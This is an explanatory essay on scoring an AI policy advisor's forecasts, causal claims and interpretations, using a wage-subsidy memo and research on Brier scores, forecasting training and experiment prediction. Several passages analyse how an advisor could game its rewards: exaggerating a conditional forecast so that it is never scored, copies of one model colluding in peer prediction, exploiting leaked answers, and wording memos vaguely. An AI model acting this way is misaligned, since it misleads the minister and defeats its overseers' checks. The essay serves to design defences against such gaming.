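*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports much worse results from 1,894 national security officials at four military education programmes. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and 73% were serving in the military. Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only 2,546 of the more than 60,000 answers were forecasts.

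The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to everything. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. They also leaned towards "yes". When Friedman gave two groups opposite versions of the same question, such as which of two terrorist groups had killed more civilians, the average probabilities added up to 110%. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not. The warning helped, but they still scored worse than if they had always answered 50%.

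The officials were even more overconfident on forecasts than on present facts, so the emphasis on present facts does not explain the difference from the Canadian results. The working conditions probably matter more. Friedman measured quick, individual intuitions on subjects that he chose. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they specialized in, usually consulted colleagues, and had to defend each judgment to a manager. They also had some choice over which forecasts to make and how to word them. A forecast that two countries are very unlikely to start a war within six months, for example, may be fairly easy. The gap between 0.074 and 0.280 therefore reflects differences in people, procedure and questions, and neither study can show how much each contributed.

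### Reading a number into vague prose

Most advisors express probabilities in words instead of numbers, and readers have interpreted other phrases besides Kent's "serious possibility" in different ways. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as favourable odds.

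Friedman and colleagues measured how much such vagueness reduces accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded each probability to the middle of a wider range, as if the forecaster had chosen from a short list of phrases. The average Brier score became 31% worse with two ranges, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", and 1.9% worse with seven equal ranges. The best forecasters' scores worsened more, by 562% and 40%, because their original errors were so small. The rounding assumes that every reader knows the ranges and takes the midpoint, so misunderstandings like Kennedy's would add to these losses.

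A developer might try having a judge infer probabilities from the text instead of asking for numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, did this with human judges. For each of 99 forecasts drawn from 41 US intelligence reports, they asked experienced analysts what probability the report implied. They concluded that a prediction market, in which other analysts traded on the same questions, was more accurate than the reports.

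Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed their data and objected to the method. The five analysts had given their own forecasts just before reading each report. The probabilities they inferred from the reports had a correlation of 0.52 with those forecasts, so the analysts may have been partly reporting what they already thought. The inferred probabilities were also less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.252, compared with 0.194 for the analysts' own forecasts and 0.188 for the market. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the error was in the reports and how much came from reading them.

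A language model that infers probabilities from a memo's wording could make the same mistake, and would then reward the advisor for agreeing with the judge. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that Canadian forecasts were accurate whether or not analysts attached numbers, but that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretation of the words. Requiring the advisor to state the probability is simpler and safer.

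### Slow outcomes, rare events and failed conditions

Forecasts can take months or years to resolve. In the tournament data, forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the results are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast a policy's effects five years ahead. A developer can avoid the wait by training a model on events that have already happened, as long as its earlier training data does not cover them. But testing a five-year forecast this way requires a model trained only on data from before the last five years, which would be well behind current models.

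Rare events give very little feedback. Suppose the true chance of a banking crisis in any year is 2%. An advisor who always says 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.0200, and one who correctly says 2% has an expected score of 0.0196. If the years are independent, there is an even chance that 34 of them will pass without a crisis, which would give the careless advisor the better record. The logarithmic score, which depends on the log of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, but under it the careless advisor would receive an infinite penalty when a crisis came. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the tournament data, so developers who use the log score usually have to set a floor.

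The memo's unemployment forecast has a different problem, because it becomes void if the minister extends the scheme.

This matters more because the advisor's job is to influence the minister. Suppose the advisor believes that unemployment has a 60% chance of passing 14% if the scheme lapses. If the advisor reports 60%, there is a 50% chance that the minister will let the scheme lapse. If the advisor claims 95%, the minister will be alarmed, and the chance of a lapse falls to 10%. If the scheme does not lapse, the forecast is void and the advisor receives no penalty.

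| Reported probability | Expected Brier score if the scheme lapses | Chance of a lapse | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.24 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 95% (exaggerated) | 0.36 | 10% | 0.04 |

The advisor does better by exaggerating because the Brier score, though normally proper, stops being so when a forecast affects whether it is scored. Dividing each score by the chance that the condition would be met restores the incentive to be honest, because the expected penalty becomes 0.24 for the honest forecast and 0.36 for the exaggerated one. But this requires the minister to give every option some known chance of being chosen, in effect by drawing lots, and few governments would decide that way.

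Training the advisor on past decisions removes its influence over them, but the cases that can be scored may still be unusual. For example, governments may let job schemes lapse mainly when unemployment is already falling. Accuracy in those cases would then be a poor guide to accuracy in others.

A designer can at least ask for a forecast under each option. Along with the warning about a lapse, the advisor might write "If the government extends the scheme at a lower rate, there is a 75% chance that youth unemployment will be below 13% in December". One of the two forecasts will resolve, whichever option the minister chooses. The difference between the forecasts still depends on an estimate of the policy's effect, which has to be tested with the methods for causal claims.

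### Scores that do not wait for the outcome

#### Consistency checks

Before the outcome is known, a checker can test whether an advisor's forecasts obey the rules of probability. If the advisor puts the chance that the opposition backs the bill at 70% and, asked separately, the chance that it does not at 45%, the two add up to 115% instead of 100%. Someone could use those probabilities as prices and sell the advisor a bet that pays $1 on each outcome, collecting $1.15 and paying out $1 whatever happened.

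Similar checks apply to conditional forecasts. Suppose the advisor gives a 40% chance that the scheme lapses, a 70% chance of unemployment above 14% if it does, and a 20% chance if it does not. The overall chance of unemployment above 14% must then be

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

If the advisor gives 55% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. The check doesn't show which, but it works even if the minister extends the scheme and the forecast about a lapse becomes void.

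In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied checks of this kind to a small model they had trained to forecast. They asked it yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028, most of which have not resolved. Training improved its results by 44% on a measure based on guaranteed winning bets and by 19% on a statistical measure. They also cite earlier work in which consistency correlated strongly with forecasting accuracy. That correlation might weaken if developers rewarded consistency itself, because a model can be consistent without being accurate. It could answer 50% to every question and its opposite, or calculate all its other answers from one bad guess.

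#### Reciprocal scoring

Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions that may never resolve. Forecasters predict the typical forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and the designer scores them by how close they come. If each group expects the other to be well informed and to give its best estimate, a forecaster's own honest estimate is a sensible prediction of the other group's. The method could therefore score the unemployment forecast even after the minister has extended the scheme.

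Rewarding the advisor for predicting opinion discourages the use of information that others lack. Suppose the advisor has found an obscure committee transcript that raises the chance of opposition support to 80%, and expects a panel that has not seen it to say 55%. The advisor would expect a squared error of 0.0625 for reporting 80% and zero for reporting 55%. If the advisor reported 55%, the minister would lose the most valuable part of the advice. The advisor and the panel could also agree on a number in advance. Copies of one language model could match each other without communicating, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The panel should therefore include people or unrelated models, and it should see the evidence the advisor found. Some questions should also resolve soon, without the forecasters knowing which, so that copying conventional opinion is risky.

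#### Peer prediction

Peer prediction methods score an answer by comparing it with other people's answers. The best known is Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. For a respondent who gives answer *k*, the basic version of the score is

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*q*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

Here *x* is the actual share of respondents who give an answer, *y* is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted, and *q* is this respondent's own prediction. The first term rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. The second reaches its maximum of zero when the respondent's prediction is exactly right.

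Suppose 100 labour economists answer whether youth unemployment would have passed 14% without the extension. All of them predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. The first term is ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for those who said yes and ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for those who said no. The second term is −0.05 for everyone. Answering honestly raises a respondent's expected score because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do. Each respondent should therefore expect their true answer to be more common than the average prediction.

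The argument assumes a large group whose members start from similar background beliefs and do not coordinate. If 30 of the 100 secretly agree to say yes whatever they think, they can raise the share of yes answers above what the others predicted and collect the reward. Copies of one model could act as such a bloc by accident. An honest majority can also be wrong, since a surprisingly common answer can still be false. Both peer prediction and reciprocal scoring therefore need regular checks against questions that do resolve.

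### Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers can train a model directly on resolved questions by rewarding accurate forecasts. They choose events from after the model's training data ends, hide everything published after the forecast date, and score the model's probability against the known outcome.

Hiding a known outcome from a forecasting model is difficult. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and kept 52,183 of the questions. More than 40% of the questions that passed an earlier filter contained the answer. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for leaked answers. The researchers also used a fixed news archive that stopped a month before each question resolved, rather than live web search, because publishers update old pages and search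 rankings can reflect later events.

Their questions had short open-ended answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gave one answer and a probability *q*, and its Brier reward was 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer was right and −*q*² if it was wrong. With this reward alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated at that probability, earns 0.0025 on average, so the reward gave little incentive to guess. Adding 1 point for a correct answer raises that average to 0.0525. The extra point does not depend on *q*, so stating its true confidence still maximizes the model's expected reward. This change cut "Unknown" to about 4% of answers and improved accuracy. It might also help an advisor that has learned to avoid forecasts.

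GRPO, a training method that compares a group of answers to the same question, can also bias a model's forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper. The common version divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and half of the model's forecasts say 5% and half say 15%. Both forecasts score equally well on average. If the event does not happen, the 5% forecasts score 0.01 above the group's mean. If it does happen, the 15% forecasts score 0.09 above the mean. The event is nine times as likely not to happen, so the two advantages balance on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both advantages 1, so training pushes the model towards 5% nine times as strongly as towards 15%.

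Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, proved a general version of this result and tested it by training models with and without the division. Dividing made the probabilities too extreme and worsened both the Brier and log scores. The share of correct top answers hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the damage. Chandak and colleagues also left the division out.

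Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket. The model searched a dated news archive and made forecasts at several points before each event resolved. After training, its Brier score on 230 later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors for all possible outcomes. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 without special training.

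To find the source of the gain, they gave different models the same fixed sets of articles. The articles that the trained model had found improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better, and with no articles it scored 0.035 better. It had therefore learned mainly to turn evidence into probabilities and, to a small extent, to find better evidence.

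Two other projects report gains from the same approach. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of the open model Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved its calibration error. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that searches the web and that they report beat four frontier models. It scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, a difference too small to establish that it forecasts better. The stronger result is that it reached about the same accuracy at roughly 5% of the cost.

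Ye and colleagues compared their models with the crowd's forecast on the same events, and every model did worse. On a geometric average, their trained model gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it, up from just under half before training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a slightly higher probability than the trained model did. The comparison somewhat favors the crowd, which could use any source, while the models could read only the news archive. The gap could also be smaller for the best current systems, because Ye and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, only to forecast from articles that other models had found.

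### Forecasts inside a memo

All of these projects trained and tested models on separate questions, each with a defined event and deadline. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. They found that calibration also improved on three benchmarks of factual and scientific questions, so the training taught the model something more general than how to predict the news. But the answers on those benchmarks are also short, and none of the four projects reports whether the forecasts in a model's free-form advice improved.

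The gain may not fully carry over to memos, where the advisor chooses what to forecast. A model trained to get a good Brier score could predict that the statistics office will publish on schedule and leave out any forecast about the opposition. It could also give a careful estimate of 45% when asked directly but write in the memo that the opposition "may well" back the bill.

A developer could test for both problems by having officials list the events that matter to a decision before the advisor writes anything. Models with and without forecast training would then write memos on the same decisions, each ending with a table of dated forecasts and probabilities. The developer would also ask each model separately for the probability of each listed event, then record how many of those events the memo covers, how far its probabilities differ from the model's direct answers, and how accurate both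 sets are once the outcomes are known. The developer should also ask readers who have not seen the table what probability the prose conveys. If they answer 70% where the table gives 45%, an advisor with an excellent Brier score could still mislead the minister.

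## Testing causal claims without seeing the alternative

A forecast can be scored once its outcome is known. The memo's claim that the wage subsidy, and not the economic recovery, cut youth unemployment from 15% to 12% can never be scored this way, because it depends on what would have happened without the subsidy, which nobody can observe. A designer can still test part of such a claim.

### The missing outcome

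A policy's causal effect is the difference between the outcome with the policy, *Y*₁, and the outcome for the same people at the same time without it, *Y*₀.

effect = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀

The scheme went ahead, so *Y*₁ is 12%. *Y*₀ is the counterfactual, the rate today if there had been no scheme, and no statistics office can publish it. If *Y*₀ is 15%, the scheme lowered the rate by three points and the memo is right. If it is 12%, the scheme did not change the rate. The two published rates are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the memo is right.

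The memo in effect uses the old rate, 15%, as an estimate of what the rate would have been without the scheme. Other regions might provide a better estimate. Suppose the government ran the scheme in only some regions, the memo's figures describe those regions, and comparable regions without the scheme also improved over the year.

| Regions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the scheme | 15% | 12% | −3 points |
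| Without the scheme | 15% | 13% | −2 points |
| Difference | | | −1 point |

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It implies that two of the three points would have come without the scheme, so the effect claimed in the memo is three times the real one. If a million young people are in the labour force in the scheme regions, one point is 10,000 people, and the scheme cost 400 million, or 40,000 per job. Under the memo's claim, it created 30,000 jobs at about 13,300 each.

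The estimate holds only if unemployment in the scheme regions would also have fallen by two points without the scheme. This is the "parallel trends" assumption, and nobody can check it directly because nobody observed those regions without the scheme. If the government picked regions where a large factory was about to open, unemployment would have fallen by more than two points anyway, and the scheme did less than the table implies. If it picked regions in long-term decline, the scheme probably did more.

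The comparison is also valid only if the scheme did not affect the comparison regions. If subsidized firms took business from competitors in neighboring regions, unemployment there might have been only 12.5% without the scheme. The scheme would then have lowered unemployment by half a percentage point in its own region and raised it by half a point in the neighboring ones.

Figures from earlier years can partly test this assumption. If the two groups of regions changed at similar rates for a decade before the scheme, the assumption is more plausible. If the scheme regions were already improving by half a point a year more than the others, the estimate falls to half a point. But earlier figures can't rule out another cause that began at the same time as the scheme, such as a factory that opened that month.

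### Why a source that names the cause is not enough

To check the claim that the scheme cut unemployment, a factuality reward would search for a page stating it. The labour ministry's press release is such a page, and it raised the memo's precision to 0.80 in the earlier example. Searching works for a date of birth because someone recorded the date and other sources copied it. But nobody could record what the unemployment rate would have been without the scheme. The press release can therefore report only the ministry's belief or an estimate based on assumptions, and newspapers that repeat it add no evidence.

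A checker that accepts such pages rewards agreement with published opinion. That opinion may be right, but ministries have more reason to publicize their successes than their failures. An advisor trained this way could end up repeating a department's own announcements to its minister.

A better checker would record whether each source based its conclusion on a randomized trial, a comparison with other regions or a before-and-after comparison, or merely asserted it. Even a sound method may not settle the matter, because competent researchers can draw different conclusions from the same data.

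### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same cross-country survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team chose its own method. Of the researchers, 83% had taught data analysis, and 70% had published on the subject or on a relevant method. The organizers recorded each team's decisions, expecting these to explain most of the differences in the results.

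A quarter of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, 17% were positive and significant, and 58% were not significant. Of the teams' 89 overall conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data could not test it. The teams' recorded decisions explained very little of the variation.

Critics thought the disagreement looked larger than it was. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90% of the standardized estimates were very close to zero, between −0.037 and 0.037. Two almost identical estimates can differ in statistical significance. The organizers agreed in their *Reply to Mathur et al* (Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, 2023) that a focus on significance can mislead, but noted that many of the conclusions had supported the hypothesis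 despite the small effects.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data contained six measures of support, covering areas from pensions to housing, and teams could combine different countries and years. Much of the variation was also between results from the same team. In *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023), the lead organizers put the share of variance between teams at 11.2% and argued that this was enough to produce broad disagreement in their conclusions. A later review, *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, left the project out because teams had reported several results for the same hypothesis and it was unclear which one to use.

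Engzell's most serious objection for a checker is that the survey data were poorly suited to a causal question. If he is right, all 73 teams could have agreed and still been wrong about the cause.

If a checker had relied on one team's verdict, its rating of the immigration claim would have depended on which team it found. Comparing effect sizes would have shown that nearly all the estimates were tiny. The advisor should therefore state how large an effect it is claiming, because "the scheme cut youth unemployment by about one percentage point" is easier to compare with evidence than "the scheme cut youth unemployment".

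In a larger project published in Nature in April 2026, independent analysts re-examined 100 studies. According to the Max Planck Society's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*, most reanalyses broadly supported the original claims, but every analyst reached the original conclusion for only about a third of the studies. Observational studies held up less well than experiments, so a checker has reason to give a trial more weight than a regional comparison.

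### Reporting a range instead of a single number

In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticizes analysts who present a policy's consequences as certain when their conclusions depend on unsupported assumptions. The bad practices he lists include "duelling certitudes", where rival analysts each give a confident answer, and "wishful extrapolation". In *Manski Acceptance speech Frontiers Award 18th edition* (2026), he says the underlying problem is that nobody observes what would have happened under a different policy. He argues that false certainty harms society partly because it hides the value of further research and of decisions designed to cope with uncertainty.

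Manski proposes that analysts instead express partial knowledge by stating an assumption and reporting every effect consistent with both it and the data. The table shows this for the wage subsidy.

| Assumption about the scheme regions | Rate without the scheme | Effect of the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −88 to +12 points |
| The rate would not have risen above 15%, and the scheme did no harm | 12% to 15% | −3 to 0 points |
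| The rate would have fallen by within one point of the fall elsewhere | 12% to 14% | −2 to 0 points |
| The rate would have fallen by within half a point of the fall elsewhere | 12.5% to 13.5% | −1.5 to −0.5 points |
| The rate would have fallen exactly as it did elsewhere | 13% | −1 point |

Without any assumption, the data put almost no limits on the effect. Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible effects, and Manski values ranges because they show this trade-off. Here the minister can see that the evidence shows a benefit only if the two groups of regions would have stayed within one point of each other. Someone who doubts that they would have fallen equally may still accept a difference of up to half a point.

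A range can be enough for a decision, though many economists prefer a single estimate and a minister may too. If the effect lies between half a point and one and a half points, the scheme costs between about 26,700 and 80,000 for each person it keeps out of unemployment. A minister willing to pay 100,000 per person would extend the scheme wherever in that range the effect lies, and one willing to pay only 20,000 would let it lapse. If the minister's limit is 50,000, the decision depends on where the effect lies, so a better study could be worth paying for.

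The half point is a choice, and it is no more observable than exact equality. Past data can inform that choice. If the yearly changes in the two groups had differed by two points in several earlier years, half a point would be too optimistic. A checker can examine that record and test whether the range follows from the assumption, but cannot mark the range correct. The checker should also give credit for narrowing a range when the evidence justifies it. Otherwise, an advisor could avoid all criticism by always reporting −88 to +12.

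### Four partial tests

A stated range is the weakest of four tests that a designer can apply to a causal claim.

| Test, strongest first | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a randomized trial or strong natural experiment | Whether the policy had the claimed effect on the people studied | Other places and times, and people outside the study |
| Predicting the result of an unpublished experiment | How accurate the advisor's causal judgments usually are | Whether the claim in this memo is right |
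| Checking the claim's other observable implications | Whether known facts conflict with the claim | Rival explanations with the same implications |
| Stated assumptions with a range | Which effects the data allow | Whether the assumptions are true |

In a randomized trial, officials might offer the subsidy to half of the eligible jobseekers, chosen by lottery. The two halves differ only by chance, so the half without the offer shows roughly what would have happened to the other half without it. A natural experiment uses an existing rule or event in place of the lottery. If only people under 25 qualify, researchers can compare those just below the age limit with those just above it.

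Even a well-run trial can lead a minister to overstate the subsidy's effect on national unemployment. Suppose the trial finds five extra jobs for every 100 people offered the subsidy, but three of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people outside the trial. The result is correct for participants, but the country gains only two jobs per 100 offers. Assigning the subsidy by lottery to whole regions would capture more of this displacement.

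When there is no trial, a checker can ask what else should be true if the claim is right. If the subsidy caused the fall in youth unemployment, the fall should begin after the scheme did, and it should be larger in industries that used the subsidy heavily and among people who qualified for it. If unemployment fell just as much among 26-year-olds, who were too old to qualify, the recovery is the better explanation. A gap between the age groups is weaker evidence for the scheme than it looks, because employers may have hired 24-year-olds in place of 26-year-olds. The advisor should list these implications before seeing the data, so that it cannot pick only the ones that held.

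### Predicting experiments before publication

Predicting the result of an experiment turns a causal judgment into a forecast that can be scored. The forecaster reads the plan for the experiment, predicts the size of the effect and receives a score when the researchers release their results. A proper scoring rule works for these forecasts as it does for election forecasts.

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested how well people predict the results of an experiment. In their online experiment, nearly 10,000 participants did a simple task under 18 conditions, such as different payments or comparisons with other workers. They gave academic experts the results for three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 gave complete answers.

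The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by about 5% of the average score. Individual experts missed by 8% on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or more experience with the topic were no more accurate than the others. Untrained online workers were much less accurate than the experts at predicting the size of the results, but ranked the conditions just as well. People who were accurate on one condition tended to be accurate on others, so a forecaster's record was more useful than their credentials. But the conditions differed by roughly one paragraph of instructions, and a national job scheme involves far more.

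A broader study, *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), examined 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again informative, but forecasters overestimated effects, and the more confident ones tended to be less accurate.

#### Early results with language models

By 2024, language models matched experts at predicting the results of some experiments. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results of a large study of emotions and gender, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 that year on a wide range of social science experiments. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the model predicted the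 direction and relative strength of effects, including in unpublished studies. The unpublished studies matter because their results are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

Hewitt and colleagues' 2026 study in Nature, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author, covered 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that GPT-4 often ranked the treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone. The German newspaper taz, in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, adds that the model was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments, which are closer to the decisions a minister makes. An advisor with the same bias would predict that the subsidy cuts unemployment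 by two points when the real cut is one, and the minister would pay twice as much per job as expected.

Training language models on past experiments may help them predict how people will respond in new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions even for studies that were not in the training data.

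#### Forecasts of 2026 economics trials

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested models newer than GPT-4 on economics studies, nearly all randomized, whose results first appeared in 2026. The models read only each study's registered plan and predicted its effects in the original units. Vivalt then converted the predictions to standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people, to compare different outcomes.

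The table gives the mean squared error on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Lower is better.

| Method of prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.040 |

Astra's error was 39% lower than that of a forecast using the other papers' average, or 36% lower when each question, rather than each paper, gets equal weight. Always predicting zero did fairly well because most effects were small. A designer who rewards this kind of forecast should therefore reward improvement over predicting zero. Otherwise, an advisor could score respectably by saying that no policy does much.

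The models also gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it in 75% to 83% of cases, and wider ranges went with larger errors. The confident human forecasters in the earlier study by DellaVigna and Vivalt had been less accurate, so this is encouraging for an advisor that has to tell a minister how much it knows.

Vivalt took several precautions in case the models had already seen the results. She matched each model to papers released after its developer's stated cut-off date, searched for earlier disclosures in talks and on authors' websites, and gave the models no web access. She also asked them to flag any result they had seen before. They flagged none in the papers she used, but they did flag some in papers she had excluded because of earlier disclosures. When she removed the most accurately predicted papers, up to about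 half of the total, every model still beat the average-effect benchmark on the rest. A few leaked results are therefore unlikely to explain the models' performance.

Selection is a bigger concern. Vivalt's procedure drew 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 papers, but only 1,459, from 36 papers, remained after matching, conversion and quality checks. The sample favours studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when plans were longer.

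Astra's accuracy is also less impressive in percentage points, the unit a minister would use. Its forecasts missed by a median of 0.053 SD and a mean of 0.098 SD. When about 13% of people are unemployed, one SD of that outcome is √(0.13 × 0.87), or about 34 percentage points, so these errors would be 1.8 and 3.3 points. The dispute over the wage subsidy is about whether its effect was one point or three. Astra's errors may be smaller for unemployment than for the average outcome in the sample, but a designer should check this before using its forecasts to settle a dispute over two points.

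#### Predicting an effect without explaining it

An advisor's explanations need a separate grade from its predictions, because it could predict trial results accurately by knowing that subsidies usually have modest effects and still give the minister the wrong reason for the fall in unemployment. Bickley raises a similar concern, citing Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning that AI systems can create "illusions of understanding".

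An advisor who relies on language models to simulate the people affected by a policy could get even the direction of its effect wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes groups of models playing a game in which each player decides how much to give to a common fund. Opening contributions were close to those of human players for eight of 11 models. Letting players pay to punish others raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them for four of the nine models where a comparison was possible.

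### Carrying a result to another place

All of this evidence comes from particular people at a particular time, but the minister has to decide about next year, perhaps for the whole country. Manski (2025) argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that much recent research lacks relevance to policy because it estimates effects only for the groups that happened to receive a treatment. This criticism is too harsh when the minister is deciding about the same regions under similar conditions, but it applies fully to an advisor who promises a one-point effect nationwide based on a one-point effect in a few regions.

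Vivalt's paper gives some idea of how large the resulting errors can be. She used an older collection of 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme, such as cash transfers. For 47 combinations of a programme and an outcome, she left out one study at a time and predicted its result from the others. The median error was 0.093 SD and the mean was 0.170 SD. For an unemployment rate of about 13%, that would be roughly three and six percentage points. These errors are larger than Astra's, but the two collections contain different studies, so the comparison does not show that a model's forecast is a better guide than several earlier trials. Some of the error also comes from the studies' limited size, which would make their results differ even if the programme worked equally well everywhere.

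A checker should therefore treat the application of a past result to a new place or time as a separate claim. Evidence about the past can support "The scheme cut unemployment by one point in these regions last year", but "It would cut unemployment by one point nationwide next year" also requires reasons to think that employers, jobseekers and economic conditions are similar enough. The advisor should name the differences most likely to matter and say whether each would raise or lower the estimate. For instance, if the recovery has already made firms keen to hire, the subsidy may pay for more jobs that would have existed anyway.

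The minister could also make the national claim testable by extending the scheme in stages and drawing lots to decide which of the remaining regions go first. For a year, the regions still waiting would show roughly what happens without the subsidy, so the minister could check the advisor's estimate against an actual result.

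## Grading interpretations and recommendations

Extending the wage subsidy in stages, with a lottery to decide which regions go first, could show the minister how many jobs it creates. It would not show what the finance ministry's silence means or whether the jobs are worth the money, so the memo's interpretation and recommendation need a different kind of grading.

More facts may not settle such claims. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that political disputes can have an "excess of objectivity". Research on a complicated problem produces so many sound findings, from so many disciplines, that each side can build its case entirely from them. Further research gives both sides more findings to choose from. Sarewitz wanted the parties to discuss their disagreement about values openly before they asked scientists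 for more evidence.

Two advisors could do this with the wage subsidy. Suppose, as in the regional comparison, that youth unemployment also fell where there was no scheme.

| Facts in a memo for extending the scheme | Facts in a memo for closing it |
|---|---|
| Youth unemployment fell from 15% to 12% in the scheme regions. | Youth unemployment fell by two points in regions without the scheme. |
| 50,000 firms took part. | The scheme cost 400 million last year. |
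| The finance ministry has not objected to an extension. | The finance ministry has not endorsed an extension. |

Every claim in both memos would pass a fact-check, so both have a factual precision of 1, but a grader can still fault them for what they omit. The memo for extending the scheme leaves out the fall in the other regions, which bears directly on whether the scheme worked. The memo for closing it leaves out the larger fall in the scheme regions. The ministry's silence is harder to grade because both memos use the same fact.

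### What the silence is evidence of

Silence is evidence that the ministry opposes a bill only if it is more likely to stay silent about bills it opposes than about other bills. Suppose that, in the past, the ministry had said nothing after five weeks about 60% of the bills it later opposed and 30% of the rest. Before noticing the silence, the advisor put the chance of opposition at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Silence is twice as likely if the ministry opposes the bill, so the odds double to 2 to 3, or a 40% chance. The ministry still probably doesn't oppose the bill.

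A fact-checker can verify the record of past bills, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but the starting figure of 25% and the assumption that this bill resembles the earlier ones are judgments. Most interpretations lack such a clear record, so the grader has to assess the reasoning by asking whether the advisor separates the ministry's actions from what they may mean, considers other explanations, and identifies evidence that would distinguish between them.

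### Standards for intelligence and policy papers

Intelligence agencies already grade papers this way. After the attacks of September 11 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, a US law called for written standards of analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued them as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) lists the directive's nine standards for "tradecraft", the analyst's working methods. The table applies them to the ministry's silence.

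| ICD 203 standard, shortened | What a grader could look for in the memo |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources | How the advisor knows that the ministry has said nothing |
| Express and explain uncertainty | How likely resistance is, and why |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | The silence as a fact, resistance as a judgment |
| Analyse alternatives | The ministry may be waiting for new figures |
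| Show relevance and implications | What resistance would mean for the bill |
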